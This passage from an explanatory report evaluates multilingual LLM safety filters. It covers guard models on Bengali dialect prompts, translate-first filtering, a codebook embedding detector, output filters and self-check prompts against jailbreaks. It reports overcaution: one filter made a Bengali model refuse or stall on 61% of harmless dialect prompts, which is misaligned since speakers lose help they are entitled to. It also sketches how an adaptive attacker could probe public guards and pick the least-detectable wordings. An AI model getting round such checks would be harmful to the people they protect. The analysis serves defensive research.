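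| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 55.2% | 13.3% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 41.7% | 35.6% |
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |

NVIDIA's guard flagged harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. It appears to be the model from *CultureGuard* (2025), whose developers trained it on nine languages and say it effectively supports more than 20. That support evidently doesn't cover every way people write Bengali.

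The researchers' own filter caught the most attacks, but it had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same sources as the test prompts. It also wrongly flagged many harmless prompts, especially in dialect. With the filter in front of a small Bengali model, 61% of harmless prompts in dialect ended in a refusal or a request for clarification, compared with 33% in standard Bengali and 27% in romanised Bengali. The model alone refused only about 2% of harmless prompts, so the filter caused nearly all of these responses.

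The dialect figure is based on 28 prompts from a collection of regional hate speech, so they differed from the other prompts in subject as well as dialect. About 40% of the harmless test prompts were about sensitive topics, so the filter would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary conversation. Even so, it seems likely to block a dialect speaker who asks a sensitive question.

### Translating everything into English first

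A translate-first filter uses English classifiers, which have the best training data. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bell and colleagues that found translating first worked better than using multilingual classifiers to detect toxic text, especially in low-resource languages.

A comparison in *CREST* also suggests that a good translator and an English filter may work better than a multilingual filter for some South Asian languages. On IndicSafe, a set of South Asian prompts, the larger CREST model had an F1 score of 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9 on their English translations. WalledGuard, an English-only filter of about the same size, scored 88.1 on the translations. F1 alone doesn't show whether false alarms also fell.

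The main danger is that the filter receives a translation while the model receives the original. A mistranslation like that of MultiJail's hot-wiring request could hide the harm from the filter, yet the model may understand the original perfectly well. Mistranslation can also cause false alarms by making harmless text look harmful. Sending the model the translation instead would remove this mismatch, but the model might then answer a garbled question.

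Requests translated from English are the easiest for a translate-first filter, because the software only has to translate them back. Requests that mix languages are harder if the software is set up for a single source language and leaves some words untranslated. For romanised text, the result depends on whether the software recognises the language. A capable language model may do better here, as GPT-4 did when Al Ghanim and colleagues had it translate romanised Arabic before answering. Nobody seems to have measured how well a complete translate-first filter handles romanised or mixed-language requests, including how often it raises false alarms.

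### Comparing requests with known English attacks

Alanova and colleagues avoided both training and translation. They used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages, get similar lists. They collected 13,811 harmful English prompts, which they call a codebook, and calculated a list for each. The filter compares every new request with the whole codebook and keeps the highest similarity:

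*s*(*x*) = the largest value of *f*(*x*) · **c** over all entries **c** in the codebook

*f*(*x*) is the list for the request. Every list, treated as a vector, has a length of 1, so identical texts score 1. The filter blocks the request if *s*(*x*) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.66, for example, it would block a Russian request that scored 0.72 and pass one that scored 0.58.

The researchers translated English test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with Google Translate and a smaller translation model. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the filter caught when the researchers allowed at most 1% false alarms.

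| Test prompts | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collection as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Another collection of typical attack texts | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (varied harmful content) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The kind of prompt mattered far more than its language. Translation lowered the filter's score by 4 to 13 points on typical attack texts, which often share the same phrases. On Aegis, the filter caught almost nothing in any language, including English. In the example with a million requests, a filter with a 5% catch rate would flag five requests correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

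The paper also reports that the filter prevented 96.2% of successful attacks on three models with the first collection, and says it did so under strict limits on false alarms. The two claims don't fit together, because a filter that catches about a quarter of harmful prompts can't normally prevent nearly all successful attacks. The detailed results show a much looser limit on false alarms. In one Russian test, five attacks succeeded, which the paper gives as 62.5% of the requests that got through, so only eight of the 500 requests can have passed.

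Such a setting can also block many harmless prompts. In another of the paper's tests on the same collection, the filter with the full codebook caught 70% to 98% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 80% of the harmless ones in English and 29% to 55% in the other languages. Translated prompts, harmful or not, tend to be less similar to an English codebook, so one threshold for all languages produces different false-alarm rates. A separate threshold for each language would even these out, but setting it would require collecting harmless prompts in that language.

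The study didn't test romanised or mixed requests. The method should handle them only as well as the embedding model does. If that model can't capture the meaning of a romanised request, the request probably won't resemble anything in the codebook.

### Checking the answer

Atil and colleagues tested two defences as well as their two jailbreaks. For the first defence, they trained a small output filter on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain requests from HarmBench in ten languages, then tested whether it could recognise unsafe answers from all six of their models. For the filter, they counted garbled answers as unsafe.

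Although the training included no answers to jailbreaks, the best versions of the filter had F1 scores (from 0 to 1) of 0.87 on answers to the logic attack and 0.89 on answers to the jailbreak template. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best score was 0.68, because only 55% of the flags were right. Atil and colleagues conclude that the filter carries over to jailbreaks but not to ordinary answers from other models.

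The rarity of unsafe answers to plain requests is a better explanation. In the paper's HarmBench results, about 64% of the answers to the template were unsafe, compared with about 15% of those other models' answers to plain requests. Given these shares, the reported scores imply that the filter wrongly flagged roughly 20% of the safe answers to the template and 13% of the safe answers to plain requests. The garbled answers make both estimates rough, but the filter seems to have been no worse on plain requests. Unsafe answers would be even rarer in everyday use, where a false-alarm rate of 13% would make the filter unusable.

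The second defence is a prompt that tells the model to write its answer, label it safe or unsafe, and revise it if needed. This requires building nothing extra, but the check depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to the jailbreak template, with the last column calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Model | Language | Without the defence | With the defence |
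|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Swahili | 47.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Bengali | 82.0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Telugu | 58.0% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 99.0% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Swahili | 85.5% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | English | 47.5% | 85% |

The defence worked well on the two commercial models but sometimes backfired on the open ones. The instruction to write a full answer before checking it may have encouraged Llama to comply. On AdvBench, the defence also raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers to plain English requests from about 3 to 48 out of 520. All the requests were harmful, so the tests don't measure how often the defence would spoil a good answer to a harmless question.

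### An attacker who knows about the filter

The results above all come from fixed sets of prompts, and no attacker rewrote a prompt after a filter blocked it. The results therefore measure how filters handle attacks that have not been adapted to evade them.

An adaptive attack on the codebook filter looks fairly easy. Its embedding model is public, so an attacker who guessed which one a company used could measure how similar each new wording is to typical attack texts and keep the least similar. Anyone can also download PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard and search for the language, script and phrasing they miss most often. The chatbot must still understand the wording, which limits the search but doesn't make an attack impossible, as misspelt Hinglish showed.

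A filter helps most when it catches the harmful requests that the model behind it would answer. If the filter misses 10% of harmful requests in English, the model would answer 5% of all harmful requests, and the two fail independently, then 0.5% get past both. Under the same assumption, 18% get past both in a language where the filter misses 60% and the model would answer 30%. The filter and the model are likely to be weak in the same languages if they share their pretraining, as Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 do.
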